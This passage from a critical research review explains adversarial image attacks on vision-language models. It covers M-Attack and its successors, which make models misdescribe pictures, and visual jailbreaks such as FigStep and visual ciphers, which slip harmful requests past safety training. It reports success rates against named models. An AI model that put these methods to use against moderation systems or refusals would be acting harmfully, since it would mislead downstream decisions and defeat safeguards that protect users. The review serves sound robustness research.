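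The overlap between crops also matters, because without it different parts of the picture might develop in unrelated directions. The smallest square crop that M-Attack allows is 158 pixels wide, so it always contains the central 92 by 92 pixels of the 224-pixel image. Every step therefore works on the centre, where changes that help in many different crops can build up. A pixel 20 pixels from both the top and left edges would be inside only about one in ten of these smallest crops. The edges change less often, and as part of a different view each time, so they can pick up more varied details.

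In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) later found that the gradients of neighbouring crops have almost nothing in common, even though the crops share many pixels. They designed the successor, M-Attack-V2, to average several crops at each step.

The formal justification for M-Attack is much weaker than the experiments. Li and colleagues require that any two crops together cover at least as large an area as either one alone, which is meant to guarantee variety. As written, this condition holds for any two regions, even identical ones, so they must have meant that the combined area should be strictly larger. In an appendix, they also argue that comparing parts of images gives a lower matching cost than comparing whole images, and that the attack is therefore stronger. This argument relies on loosely stated conditions,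 and a better match doesn't imply a stronger attack, as their whole-image experiment shows.

### How the scores are computed

Li and colleagues measure success in two ways. For the ASR, they compare the model's captions of the altered source and the target, as in the tests of the frequency-domain attack. But they count an attack as successful if a language model rates the captions' similarity above 0.3, rather than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

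That is a low bar, because the judge's instructions assign 0.3 to 0.5 to captions that share a general theme but are not highly similar. Captions with the same subject score at least 0.5. If the model described the altered boat picture as a birthday table with balloons, the attack could count as a success even though the answer mentioned neither a child nor cake.

The KMR uses human-written keywords for each target image, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o checks which keywords appear in the model's description, and accepts words with similar meanings, such as "chew" for "bite". The researchers reviewed 20% of these checks by hand. They report the KMR at three thresholds, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, which they describe as matching at least one keyword, over half and all. If the model describes the boat picture as a child sitting beside a cake, it matches two of the three keywords, or 0.67.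 The image then counts as a match at 0.25 and 0.5 but not at 1.0.

KMR at 0.25 includes some accidental matches, since an unrelated picture can also contain a child or someone eating. AttackVLM scored 8% on this measure with GPT-4o at budgets of 4, 8 and 16, while its ASR stayed at 1% or 2%. A real effect should grow with the budget, so most of that 8% is probably chance.

Neither measure requires the description to omit the source image's content. The judge is instructed not to lower the rating much for extra information unless it contradicts the other caption, and the keyword check counts only the target's keywords. A description of a boat with a child on deck eating cake could match all three keywords. The scores measure how often the model describes the target's content, but not how often it leaves out what is really in the picture.

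### The results of 2025

The main test used 100 images from an earlier competition on adversarial attacks, with ε = 16. The models tested were current at the time but are now well behind the leading ones.

| Model | ASR (%) | KMR at 0.25 (%) | KMR at 0.5 (%) | KMR at 1.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 82 | 54 | 13 |
| GPT-4.5 | 95 | 82 | 53 | 15 |
| o1 | 94 | 83 | 67 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78 | 75 | 53 | 11 |
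| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81 | 78 | 59 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 31 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 30 | 16 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 35 | 30 | 20 | 6 |

In the same test on GPT-4o, AnyAttack had an attack success rate of 42%, SSA-CWA 9% and AttackVLM 2%. SSA-CWA's 9% is not directly comparable with its 22% on Bard, because this test counted an attack as successful only if the model described the content the attacker had chosen.

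M-Attack usually conveyed the general subject of the target but rarely all of its details. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each mentioned every keyword for at most 13% of the images. GPT-4o mentioned at least half of the keywords for 54% of the images, which is still a strong result given that the attacker never contacted the model while making them.

Models that reason before they answer did no better. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning happens only in text, while the reasoning and ordinary versions of a model have similar vision components. If so, the reasoning starts from visual tokens that already suggest a child and a cake. The near-identical rates within each model family fit this explanation.

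Li and colleagues also ran a larger test with 1,000 images. M-Attack's ASR on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 87%, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 29% to 19%. If the true rate on GPT-4o were 87%, a random sample of 100 images would reach 95% only about once in a hundred tries, so the original images may have been easier than average. The 1,000-image test also shows how much the results depend on the similarity threshold:

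| Similarity required | GPT-4o (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 87 | 76 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 44 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 28 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |

On GPT-4o, about a quarter of all images passed at a threshold of 0.3 but failed at 0.4, and the model's descriptions of those images were at most loosely related to the target. AnyAttack slightly outperformed M-Attack on Claude at 0.3, with 21%, but M-Attack did far better on GPT-4o at 0.5, with 61% against 8%. M-Attack's main advantage is that it makes models describe the target more accurately, which a threshold of 0.3 partly hides.

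### Smaller changes to the image

A budget of 16 can leave visible texture, especially on smooth areas such as sky. Li and colleagues repeated the 100-image test with smaller budgets:

| ASR (%) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, ε = 4 | 26 | 11 | 1 |
| M-Attack, ε = 8 | 82 | 46 | 5 |
| M-Attack, ε = 16 | 95 | 78 | 29 |
| AnyAttack, ε = 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
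| AnyAttack, ε = 8 | 13 | 14 | 6 |
| AnyAttack, ε = 16 | 42 | 48 | 23 |

Halving the perturbation budget ε from 16 to 8 barely protected GPT-4o but nearly eliminated the effect on Claude. M-Attack's KMR at 0.25 on Claude was 5% at ε = 4 and 8% at ε = 8, which seems to be about what chance would produce. Even at ε = 4, about a quarter of the attacks on GPT-4o succeeded.

With a limit of 16 steps per pixel value (ε = 16), M-Attack changed pixel values by about 8 steps on average, compared with about 12 for AnyAttack and 15 for SSA-CWA. Li and colleagues judge visibility from these averages and from sample pictures. Testing whether people notice the changes would give better evidence, because the same average change can be much easier to see in a clear sky than in grass.

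### Which parts of the method matter

Li and colleagues removed or changed one part of M-Attack at a time. Cropping the source image was essential, but cropping the target made only a marginal difference. Replacing the three encoders with one reduced ASR and KMR by about 40%. The table shows the effect of leaving out individual encoders and of changing the crop size. Claude's baseline in these tests is 26% because they use a step size of 1. The main results report 29% with a step size of 0.75, which worked better on Claude.

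| ASR (%) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard M-Attack (crops of 50–100%) | 95 | 78 | 26 |
| Without ViT-B/32 | 91 | 81 | 3 |
| Without ViT-B/16 | 85 | 76 | 17 |
| Without ViT-g-14 | 66 | 39 | 17 |
| Crops of 10–40% | 57 | 63 | 0 |
| Crops of 10–90% | 90 | 81 | 12 |
| Crops of 50–90% | 95 | 85 | 22 |

The crop results support the explanation about overlap. When crops covered 10% to 40% of the image, they often overlapped little or not at all, and success dropped on all three models.

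The encoder results are harder to explain. The attacks on Claude depended almost entirely on ViT-B/32, while ViT-g-14 mattered most for those on GPT-4o and Gemini. Li and colleagues infer that Claude relies more on consistent overall structure and the other two more on detail. Patch size might also matter. Anthropic's documentation for its current models gives patches of 28 by 28 pixels, closer in size to ViT-B/32's than to the other two encoders'. However, nothing published shows that Claude 3.5 used the same size, and the three CLIP models also differ in training data and capacity. Using BLIP-2 in place of a CLIP model made the attacks work better against GPT-4o and Gemini but worse against Claude, so no single set of surrogates was best for every target.

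Claude's low rates may therefore partly reflect the choice of surrogates. An attacker with encoders more like Claude's might have done considerably better, so 29% is better read as the result of this attack than as a measure of the model's robustness.

Li and colleagues also replaced cropping with other random changes. Rotating or shifting the source worked reasonably well, but changing its colours did not. They conclude that the attack needs to work on local parts of the image. That may be right, but rotating and shifting also move the perturbation relative to the encoder's patches, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit comes from richer local detail or from a pattern that no longer depends on its exact position. Both effects probably contribute.

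The choice of optimiser mattered less. Adding momentum, which carries part of each earlier gradient into the next step, raised the ASR on Gemini from 78% to 91% but lowered it on Claude from 29% to 20%. The Adam optimiser gave 95% on GPT-4o, 86% on Gemini and 28% on Claude. Very small step sizes were clearly worse. With α = 0.25, the ASR on GPT-4o was 71%, probably because the search could not finish in 300 steps.

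### What "over 90%" means

The title of Li and colleagues' paper claims a success rate of over 90% against three OpenAI models, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The claim holds only for the 100-image test, with ε = 16 and a required similarity of 0.3. It doesn't extend to the Gemini or Claude models, and GPT-4o fell below 90% on the larger set of images. The models also received the altered pictures without an added step to clean them first.

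The percentage refers to false descriptions, not jailbreaks. M-Attack's objective contains no forbidden request and does not reward harmful answers. In the tests, the models only had to describe pictures, so the tests did not measure any effect on refusals.

False descriptions can still do damage when a decision depends on them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a moderation system that removes a landscape photograph because a model describes it as violent. An attacker might also want a violent picture to pass as a landscape. In both cases, the moderation system can make the wrong decision even if its question to the model is well chosen and it applies its rules correctly. Testing the system with differently worded questions would not reveal the problem, because the attacker changes only the picture.

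## How vulnerable are the models of late 2026 to these altered images?

In tests published in October 2026, altered images made GPT-6 Astra describe something resembling the attacker's target picture 60% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 97% of the time. Zhao and colleagues made the images with M-Attack-V2, the successor to M-Attack. They first published the method in February 2026 with tests on older models, and the October version of their paper adds tests on newer models. Both versions use M-Attack's measures, and their main test uses 100 images and a perturbation budget of ε = 16.

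| ASR (%) | Version of the paper | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | February | 98 | 100 |
| Claude 4.0, with thinking | February | 8 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | February | 83 | 97 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 40 | 60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | October | 40 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | October | 85 | 97 |

The October tests also cover GPT-6 Luna, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The paper's abstract leaves these three out, so the October rows above may not be representative of current models.

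### Why M-Attack's steps pull in different directions

Zhao and colleagues found that M-Attack's gradients were nearly orthogonal from one crop to the next, so each step did little to build on the previous one.

They give two reasons. First, moving the crop by a few pixels changes which pixels share a patch, which sharply changes the gradient. Second, M-Attack crops the target as well as the source. A new source crop changes which part of the boat picture the attacker is working on, but a new target crop changes the goal, so one step may aim for the child's face and the next for half a cake.

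M-Attack-V2 makes four changes:

- It averages the gradients of ten source crops at every step.
- It keeps at least 90% of the target in view, with small rotations and occasional mirroring. It also adds two auxiliary targets, the photographs in a large collection whose CLIP embeddings are closest to the target's. Together they count for 0.3 as much as the target itself.
- It carries gradients from earlier crops forward with momentum, and uses the Adam optimiser.
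- It uses four CLIP encoders, chosen from a larger pool. One has 14-pixel patches, one has 16-pixel patches and two have 32-pixel patches.

With ten crops averaged per step, each step takes about 17 times as much computation as a step of M-Attack by the paper's formula, before counting the extra encoder. A lighter version with two crops took 24 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card, compared with 22 for M-Attack.

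### What the variance bound shows

Let *g*ₖ be the gradient from crop *k*, μ the average gradient over all possible crops, and σ² the average squared distance between *g*ₖ and μ. If ĝ is the mean of *K* gradients, Zhao and colleagues' bound is

Var(ĝ) ≤ σ²/*K* + ((*K* − 1)/*K*) · ρ̄σ²

where ρ̄ is the average correlation between the deviations of two crops from μ. If the deviations are uncorrelated, ten crops reduce the variance to a tenth. If they are perfectly correlated, averaging achieves nothing. With ρ̄ = 0.1, ten crops reduce the variance to at most 19% of its original value, and no number of crops is guaranteed to bring it below 10%.

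The second term is unnecessary here because M-Attack-V2 draws its crops independently. For a given image, their deviations cancel on average, so the variance is exactly σ²/*K*.

This also explains why near-orthogonal gradients are a problem. For independent crops, the average dot product of two gradients equals the squared length of the shared part, μ, so a value near zero means that the gradients have little in common. Suppose the part specific to each crop is about ten times as long as the shared part. Averaging ten crops leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the rest by a factor of about three, so the useful direction makes up a much larger share of the averaged gradient.

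The bound shows only that the attacker gets a better estimate of the average gradient on the open surrogate encoders, not that following this estimate fools a closed model. More crops reduce the noise in the estimate, but Zhao and colleagues found that transfer peaked at 10 to 20 crops. They suspect that a little noise prevents overfitting, which fits the earlier finding that M-Attack works better when its optimisation is made harder.

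Their second theorem, about the auxiliary targets, is less informative. It gives an upper limit on how far each method's goal drifts from the target. The limit for M-Attack-V2 is lower only if the gentler cropping prevents more drift than the auxiliary images add, and the actual drift may be well below either limit.

### The choice of encoders did much of the work

The February version tests the parts of M-Attack-V2 separately. On Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, M-Attack succeeded 37% of the time, the full M-Attack-V2 67%, and M-Attack-V2 without crop averaging and auxiliary targets 62%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 83%, 97% and 93%. Crop averaging and auxiliary targets, the two changes supported by theorems, therefore added only four or five points, and most of the improvement came from the encoders and the optimiser. Removing momentum lowered the rate by only one point on each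 model. Replacing Adam with plain sign steps lowered the rate on Claude from 67% to 46%.

Zhao and colleagues also tried pairs of similar encoders. DINOv2, in the last row, was trained on images without captions and has 14-pixel patches.

| ASR (%) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94 | 6 | 92 |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96 | 16 | 91 |
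| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79 | 70 | 59 |
| Two DINOv2 encoders | 91 | 5 | 81 |

Claude 3.7 was easier to fool than Gemini 2.5 Pro when the attack used the 32-pixel encoders, but it seemed almost immune when the attack used only the 14-pixel encoders. This difference suggests that Claude's low attack success rates were partly due to the choice of surrogates, and it is much stronger evidence for this than the original M-Attack tests gave. It still doesn't prove that Claude used large patches.

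### FOA-Attack and MPCAttack

Two other successors to M-Attack change what the attacker matches. M-Attack compares one embedding for each crop. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, also match the embeddings of individual patches. Their method, FOA-Attack, groups each image's patch embeddings into three clusters; one might represent the cake and another the table. It then pairs the altered image's clusters with the target's using optimal transport, which finds the closest overall matching between two sets. During the search, it gives less weight to encoders whose loss is falling quickly, so that an encoder that is easy to fool doesn't dominate.

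If the attack fails, FOA-Attack tries again with five clusters. If "fails" means failing on the closed model, FOA-Attack gets two attempts to M-Attack's one, which would make the comparison slightly unfair. The benefit looks modest either way. In Zhao and colleagues' February tests, FOA-Attack scored 94% on GPT-5, 13% on Claude 4.0 and 86% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all within five points of M-Attack.

*Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a wider range of surrogates. Its method, MPCAttack, combines CLIP, DINOv2 and the image encoder of InternVL3, a small open vision-language model. InternVL3 also captions the source and target images, and MPCAttack blends CLIP's text embeddings of these captions with the image embeddings. It then joins all the features into one vector and moves the altered image's vector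 towards the target's and away from the source's.

### An outside check on the older attacks

Li, Xu and colleagues independently re-ran M-Attack and FOA-Attack on 1,000 images, but did not test M-Attack-V2.

| ASR (%) | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 57.6 | 67.6 | 3.5 | 49.2 |
| FOA-Attack | 63.9 | 69.3 | 7.3 | 50.4 |
| MPCAttack | 78.4 | 88.0 | 8.2 | 78.9 |

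M-Attack's 67.6% on GPT-5 is far below the 98% that Zhao and colleagues report. A stricter criterion could explain much of the gap. On the other three models, M-Attack's developers measured rates close to those in the first row when they required a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0.3. The new tests may also be harder for other reasons, such as a different judge model.

The gap on one open model is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues report a 90% success rate for M-Attack on Qwen2.5-VL, while Li, Xu and colleagues report 17.3% on its 7-billion-parameter version. A change of threshold would have to remove four-fifths of the successes to account for this. The two teams may have used different model sizes or image settings. Until the cause is known, success rates from these papers shouldn't be compared directly with each other.

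Li, Xu and colleagues also counted how often a model's description stopped matching the original picture, whether or not it matched the attacker's target. By this measure, M-Attack succeeded 53.2% of the time on Claude 3.5 and 88.7% on GPT-5. Claude 3.5 was hard to steer towards a chosen target, but it often failed to describe the real picture. Some of those failures could be ordinary variation between descriptions, since the weakest attack in the comparison scored 36.1% on Claude 3.5 and there is no figure for unaltered images.

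A caption can also resemble the target without getting its details right. The paper's supplement tests this by showing the model the altered source and asking yes-or-no questions about the target picture. The attacks succeeded only 28% to 36% of the time on GPT-5, and 54% to 63% on GPT-4o. The images differ from those in the caption test, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but an attacker who needs a particular false answer will probably succeed less often than the caption scores suggest.

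### The order of the developers' models has reversed

In February, the altered images almost always fooled GPT-5 but usually failed against Claude 4.0. In October, they almost always fooled Claude Sonnet 5.5, while about 40% of them failed against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The improvements in M-Attack-V2 can't explain this reversal, because it also appears with the original M-Attack, whose success rate fell from 98% on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra and rose from 8% on Claude 4.0 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

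Nobody outside the companies knows the cause, but the simplest plausible guess is that one or both developers changed their image encoders. The results on Claude 3.7 show that the attack's success depends heavily on how well the surrogate matches the target, and a new encoder could easily respond to patterns that the old one ignored. Anthropic may have changed its encoder when it raised its limits on image size with Claude 4.7. The higher limit can't matter directly, because the 224-pixel test images already fit within the old one.

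OpenAI may also have trained its newer models on altered images, or the models may have become better at noticing them. GPT-5 already showed some sign of this. In one of MPCAttack's published examples, GPT-5 correctly described the skateboarder in the target image but added that the picture had a "double-exposed grassy overlay". The attack would score lower against a model that described mainly the original picture.

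Zhao and colleagues also changed the judge that rated the captions, from GPT-4o in February to GPT-6.1 Sol in October. A stricter judge could explain part of the fall in scores on OpenAI's models, but it would probably have lowered the scores on Claude too, and those rose. Rating the February captions with the new judge would show how much of the change is due to the scoring.

Whatever the cause, the 30% result on Claude 4.0 did not predict how the later Claude model would do. Someone choosing a model for its resistance to these attacks needs results on the exact model they intend to use.

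### How precise are the new figures?

With 100 images, a success rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points in either direction. The one-point difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol is therefore too small to show that either model is more vulnerable. The 20-point improvement from M-Attack to M-Attack-V2 is probably real, since it is nearly three standard errors even if we treat the two sets of results as independent. The 12-point improvement on Claude Sonnet 5.5 is about as convincing.

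For M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra at ε = 16, the October version reports 60% in the main comparison, 68% in two other tables and 69% in a fourth. In the February version, the tables that repeat the standard setup have identical figures, as expected if they report the same run, so the October figures presumably come from separate runs. The nine-point spread could come from randomness in the crops, the model's answers or the judge's ratings, or from an unreported difference in the setup. "Between 60% and 70%" is a fairer summary than the 60% in the abstract.

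The February tables also contain mistakes. In one row, FOA-Attack matches at least half of the keywords on 80% of images but at least a quarter on only 61%, which is impossible. Another table gives M-Attack 0% on GPT-4o at a slightly larger step size but a normal 84% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the 0% is probably a missing or mistyped result. Neither error changes the overall findings, but small differences between methods shouldn't carry much weight.

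### Smaller changes and stricter matching

The following results from the February version show how M-Attack-V2 does with smaller budgets:

| ASR (%), M-Attack → M-Attack-V2 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7, with thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 4 | 26 → 58 | 1 → 2 | 15 → 38 |
| ε = 8 | 82 → 93 | 9 → 22 | 48 → 77 |
| ε = 16 | 95 → 99 | 37 → 67 | 83 → 97 |

On GPT-4o and Gemini, M-Attack-V2 more than doubled M-Attack's success rate at ε = 4, where M-Attack had the most room to improve. On Claude 3.7, both methods still needed a larger change to the image. M-Attack-V2 also uses more of the allowed change. At ε = 16, it changed pixel values by about 10 steps on average, compared with 8 for M-Attack.

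Zhao and colleagues also ran the two attacks on 1,000 images and varied the similarity that a description needs to count as a success.

| ASR (%), M-Attack → M-Attack-V2 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7, with thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of 0.3 | 87 → 98 | 29 → 63 | 71 → 92 |
| Similarity of 0.5 | 61 → 87 | 6 → 13 | 54 → 67 |
| Similarity of 0.7 | 40 → 41 | 1 → 9 | 25 → 34 |
| Similarity of 0.9 | 6 → 15 | 0.1 → 0.5 | 5 → 9 |

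At the standard threshold of 0.3, M-Attack-V2 seems to have overcome most of the difficulty of attacking Claude 3.7. But at 0.5, where the judge's instructions require the same main subject, it succeeded on only one image in eight. Most of its successes at 0.3 were descriptions with a similar theme to the target. The success rate on Claude Sonnet 5.5 could fall similarly at 0.5, so the 97% shows how often the attack pushes the description towards the target, not how often Claude describes the target well.

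The attack also works when the source is not an ordinary photograph. With chest X-rays as source images, M-Attack succeeded 31% of the time on Claude 3.7 and M-Attack-V2 83%. With overhead images of land, the rates were 48% and 73%. The targets were still the everyday photographs from the main test, so a successful attack might make the model describe an X-ray as a dog on a beach, which any doctor would notice. These results don't show whether the attack can make a model report a tumour that isn't there.

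### Does more reasoning help?

GPT-5 lets developers choose how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Zhao and colleagues used the low setting in their main February test, then repeated the test at two higher ones:

| ASR on GPT-5 (%) | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 98 | 96 | 93 |
| FOA-Attack | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 100 | 96 | 99 |

They conclude that more reasoning generally makes the model more robust, but the evidence is thin. M-Attack became slightly less successful, but FOA-Attack became slightly more so, and all the changes are small for a test of 100 images. The keyword scores offer a little more support. The share of images for which GPT-5 mentioned at least half of the target's keywords fell from 79% to 71% with M-Attack-V2 and from 65% to 60% with M-Attack, but stayed flat with FOA-Attack. Even at the high reasoning setting, GPT-5 was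 fooled nearly every time. There is no such comparison for GPT-6 Astra, so the tests don't show whether reasoning contributes to its better result.

OpenAI's o3 can use tools to zoom in on part of an image while it reasons, which earlier models with text-only reasoning couldn't do. M-Attack-V2 still succeeded on 98% of the images with o3, compared with 99% with GPT-4o, although o3 mentioned every keyword for only 23% of them, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. In one published example, o3 identified the centre of the picture as unclear and zoomed in on it, but still gave a description close to the target. Enlarging an altered region also enlarges the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues suggest training models to flag such images or refuse to describe them, since o3 sometimes detects that something is wrong but doesn't act on it.

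### Can people see the changes?

Zhao and colleagues showed participants 50 images, half of them altered with M-Attack-V2, and asked them to label each one as altered or clean. Averaged over ten groups of participants, the results were:

| | ε = 16 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images that participants spotted (%) | 42 | 27.4 |
| Clean images that participants labelled correctly (%) | 98 | 93.1 |

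At ε = 16, participants passed more than half of the altered images as clean, even though they knew to look for changes. Some of the changes were still visible. Participants wrongly flagged only 2% of the clean images, so when they flagged an image, they were right about 95% of the time at ε = 16 and about 80% of the time at ε = 8. People who scroll past a picture without a warning that it may be altered would probably notice less than the participants did. A moderator who could enlarge a suspicious image and compare it with the original would notice more.

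A second study compared four attacks at ε = 16. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack. The researchers told them that exactly half were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Participants picked 84% of AnyAttack's images, 54% of SSA-CWA's, 30% of M-Attack's and 32% of M-Attack-V2's.

All 40 images were altered, and the participants had to leave out 20 of them however visible the changes were. The 32% is therefore a measure of how altered the images look compared with each other, not a detection rate. M-Attack-V2's images look less altered than those of AnyAttack and SSA-CWA, and about the same as M-Attack's. M-Attack-V2 therefore seems to fool models more often without being noticeably easier for people to spot, though the test had only ten participants.

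## Does safety training on text carry over to pictures?

Some jailbreaks use a picture to convey a request that the model would refuse in text. Many open vision-language models use an existing language model that learned to refuse from text examples. The combined model may recognise a harmful request in text but not in a picture. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, call this a cross-modality alignment gap.

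The success rate of a picture attack isn't enough to establish whether safety training on text carries over to pictures. If the rate is high, the model might have answered the same request in text, and if it is low, the model may not have understood the picture.

### FigStep: requests written as images

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) reword a harmful request, turn it into an image of text and add a harmless typed instruction to complete what the image begins. The attack needs no access to the model's weights, unlike jailbreak images built with gradients. The text in the image is large and clear, so the attack doesn't rely on low resolution, which can weaken refusals by itself.

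The FigStep paper tested six open models from 2023 with 500 questions on ten forbidden topics. Each question was tried five times and counted as a success if manual review found any of the five answers prohibited. The average success rate was 44.8% for typed questions and 82.5% for the FigStep attack.

Some of these models had little safety training to bypass. One version of MiniGPT-4 answered 83.4% of the typed questions and 85.2% of the FigStep ones. The version built on Llama 2, which had much stricter safety training, is more informative. On seven of the ten topics, it answered an average of 5.1% of the typed questions and 76.9% of the FigStep ones.

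The largest increase, from 8.2% to 87.0%, was on CogVLM, but it is weak evidence about refusals because CogVLM often responded to typed questions by saying that the image contained no information, which Gong and colleagues counted as a safe answer. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1% and 81.6%.

Gong and colleagues also varied the wording and the format separately, on 50 questions:

| Success rate (%) | LLaVA-1.5-13B | MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | CogVLM |
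|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, typed | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| FigStep's words, all typed | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Original question as an image, with a typed request to answer it | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| FigStep | 92 | 90 | 82 |

The new wording and the image each added about 30 percentage points on LLaVA, while most of the increase on MiniGPT-4 came from the image. However, putting the original question into an image lowered LLaVA's rate from 32% to zero. Gong and colleagues think that a direct question triggers the safety training more easily, even when it appears in an image. If they are right, some of the training carried over, and FigStep needed both the new wording and the image to get around it.

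To find out why FigStep works, Gong and colleagues compared how the models represent harmless and prohibited questions. They plotted each prompt's last-layer vector using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. On MiniGPT-4, the two kinds of question formed separate groups when typed but overlapped when shown as FigStep images. They conclude that the image embeddings carry the meaning of the words but not the safety training attached to them. The plot fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because groups that overlap in two dimensions may still be easy to separate in the thousands of dimensions the model uses.

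### Newer models recognise harmful words in images

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer open models on 472 harmful requests. They typed each request, rendered it as text in an image, or replaced it with a picture of harmful content. The images all came with the same neutral typed instruction to list the steps of the activity shown.

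| Refusals (%) | Average of the ten models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, typed | 92.6 | 79.2–99.6 |
| Harmful request, rendered as text in an image | 87.5 | 61.7–100 |
| Harmful picture | 65.3 | 10.4–93.4 |

Most of these models refused written requests almost as often when the text appeared in an image as when it was typed. They refused harmful pictures much less reliably. However, a picture can be vaguer than a sentence, so in some of these cases the model may have interpreted the activity differently and given a harmless answer.

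FigStep still works on some newer models. Azulay and colleagues tried it on six models, again with five attempts per request. It succeeded on 45.9% of requests with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49.1% with the open model Qwen3-VL-235B, but only 3.8% with GPT-5.2. They didn't test the same wording as typed text, so these rates don't show how much the image contributed.

### Four visual attacks and their text versions

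Azulay and colleagues' own attacks avoid displaying the request as readable sentences. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and conveyed them in four ways:

- A visual cipher turns the request into a row of symbols and supplies a picture that explains them.
- Object replacement puts a harmless object in the place of a dangerous one, in a scene that still suggests the original.
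- Text replacement does the same with a word on something recognisable, such as a book cover.
- A visual riddle makes the model work out the harmful idea from a series of harmless pictures.

Each attack has a text version for comparison. The text cipher, for example, uses invented words instead of symbols and explains them in typed text. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and a request counted as a success if any of five answers fully complied. For the riddles, one successful combination was enough.

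| Success rate (%), text version → visual version | Cipher | Object replacement | Text replacement | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 → 40.9 | 8.1 → 4.1 | 8.1 → 12.9 | 39.6 → 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 → 8.2 | 16.9 → 11.5 | 16.9 → 14.4 | 24.5 → 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 → 97.5 | 58.8 → 52.0 | 58.8 → 32.8 | 67.9 → 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 → 14.5 | 19.0 → 45.6 | 19.0 → 48.6 | no text result |
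| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 → 87.4 | 39.0 → 41.1 | 39.0 → 58.1 | 62.3 → 38.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 → 86.2 | 29.5 → 35.6 | 29.5 → 51.5 | 51.6 → 29.6 |

The visual cipher succeeded less often on Claude (40.9%) than on Gemini 3 Flash (97.5%), but Claude's result is better evidence for the gap between text and pictures. The text cipher succeeded only 10.7% of the time on Claude, compared with 89.3% on Gemini, so Gemini would have answered most of these requests without any picture. These rates count the best of five attempts per request. With a single attempt, Claude's rates were 15.1% for the visual cipher and 4.4% for the text cipher, so the difference doesn't come only from counting the best of five.

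Even the two ciphers aren't perfectly matched, since symbols and invented words may differ in how easy they are to decode. The text cipher also puts the harmful words in the prompt as typed text, where Claude may react to them before it decodes anything. The difference in results also depended on the topic. Attacks on Claude succeeded for 6.1% of cybercrime requests with the text cipher and 72.7% with the visual one, but for misinformation the rate was 33.3% with both.

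In the other attacks, the pictures and the text are less closely matched because they may not contain the same clues. This makes the large increases on Gemini 3.1 Pro harder to interpret.

The visual version was more successful in 11 of the 23 pairs. Averaged over all 23, it did only 0.4 points better than the text version. That average depends on which attacks the team chose, and the riddles lower it sharply, but it rules out the claim that pictures always get around safety training. In these results, visual attacks work better than text attacks for some models and some kinds of picture.

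### Refusals and misunderstandings

Azulay and colleagues also recorded whether each unsuccessful answer was a refusal or a misunderstanding. The following figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 cover all five attempts per request:

| Share of answers (%) | Refused | Misunderstood | Partly complied | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text cipher | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Visual cipher | 45.8 | 37.2 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
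| Text riddle | 37.9 | 37.1 | 2.8 | 22.2 |
| Visual riddle | 25.8 | 67.8 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

Claude refused the visual cipher about half as often as the text one, but a rise in misunderstandings accounted for most of the difference. With misunderstandings excluded, Claude still fully complied with more of the visual ciphers (21%) than the text ones (4%). This correction is rough, because a model can refuse a suspicious-looking puzzle without solving it.

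The visual riddles failed mainly because Claude misunderstood about two-thirds of them. This is poor protection, because a later model that reads pictures better may solve the riddles and then comply. But among the riddles it understood, Claude complied with 17% of the visual ones and 35% of the text ones, so difficulty alone may not explain why the visual riddles did worse.

### What happens inside the models

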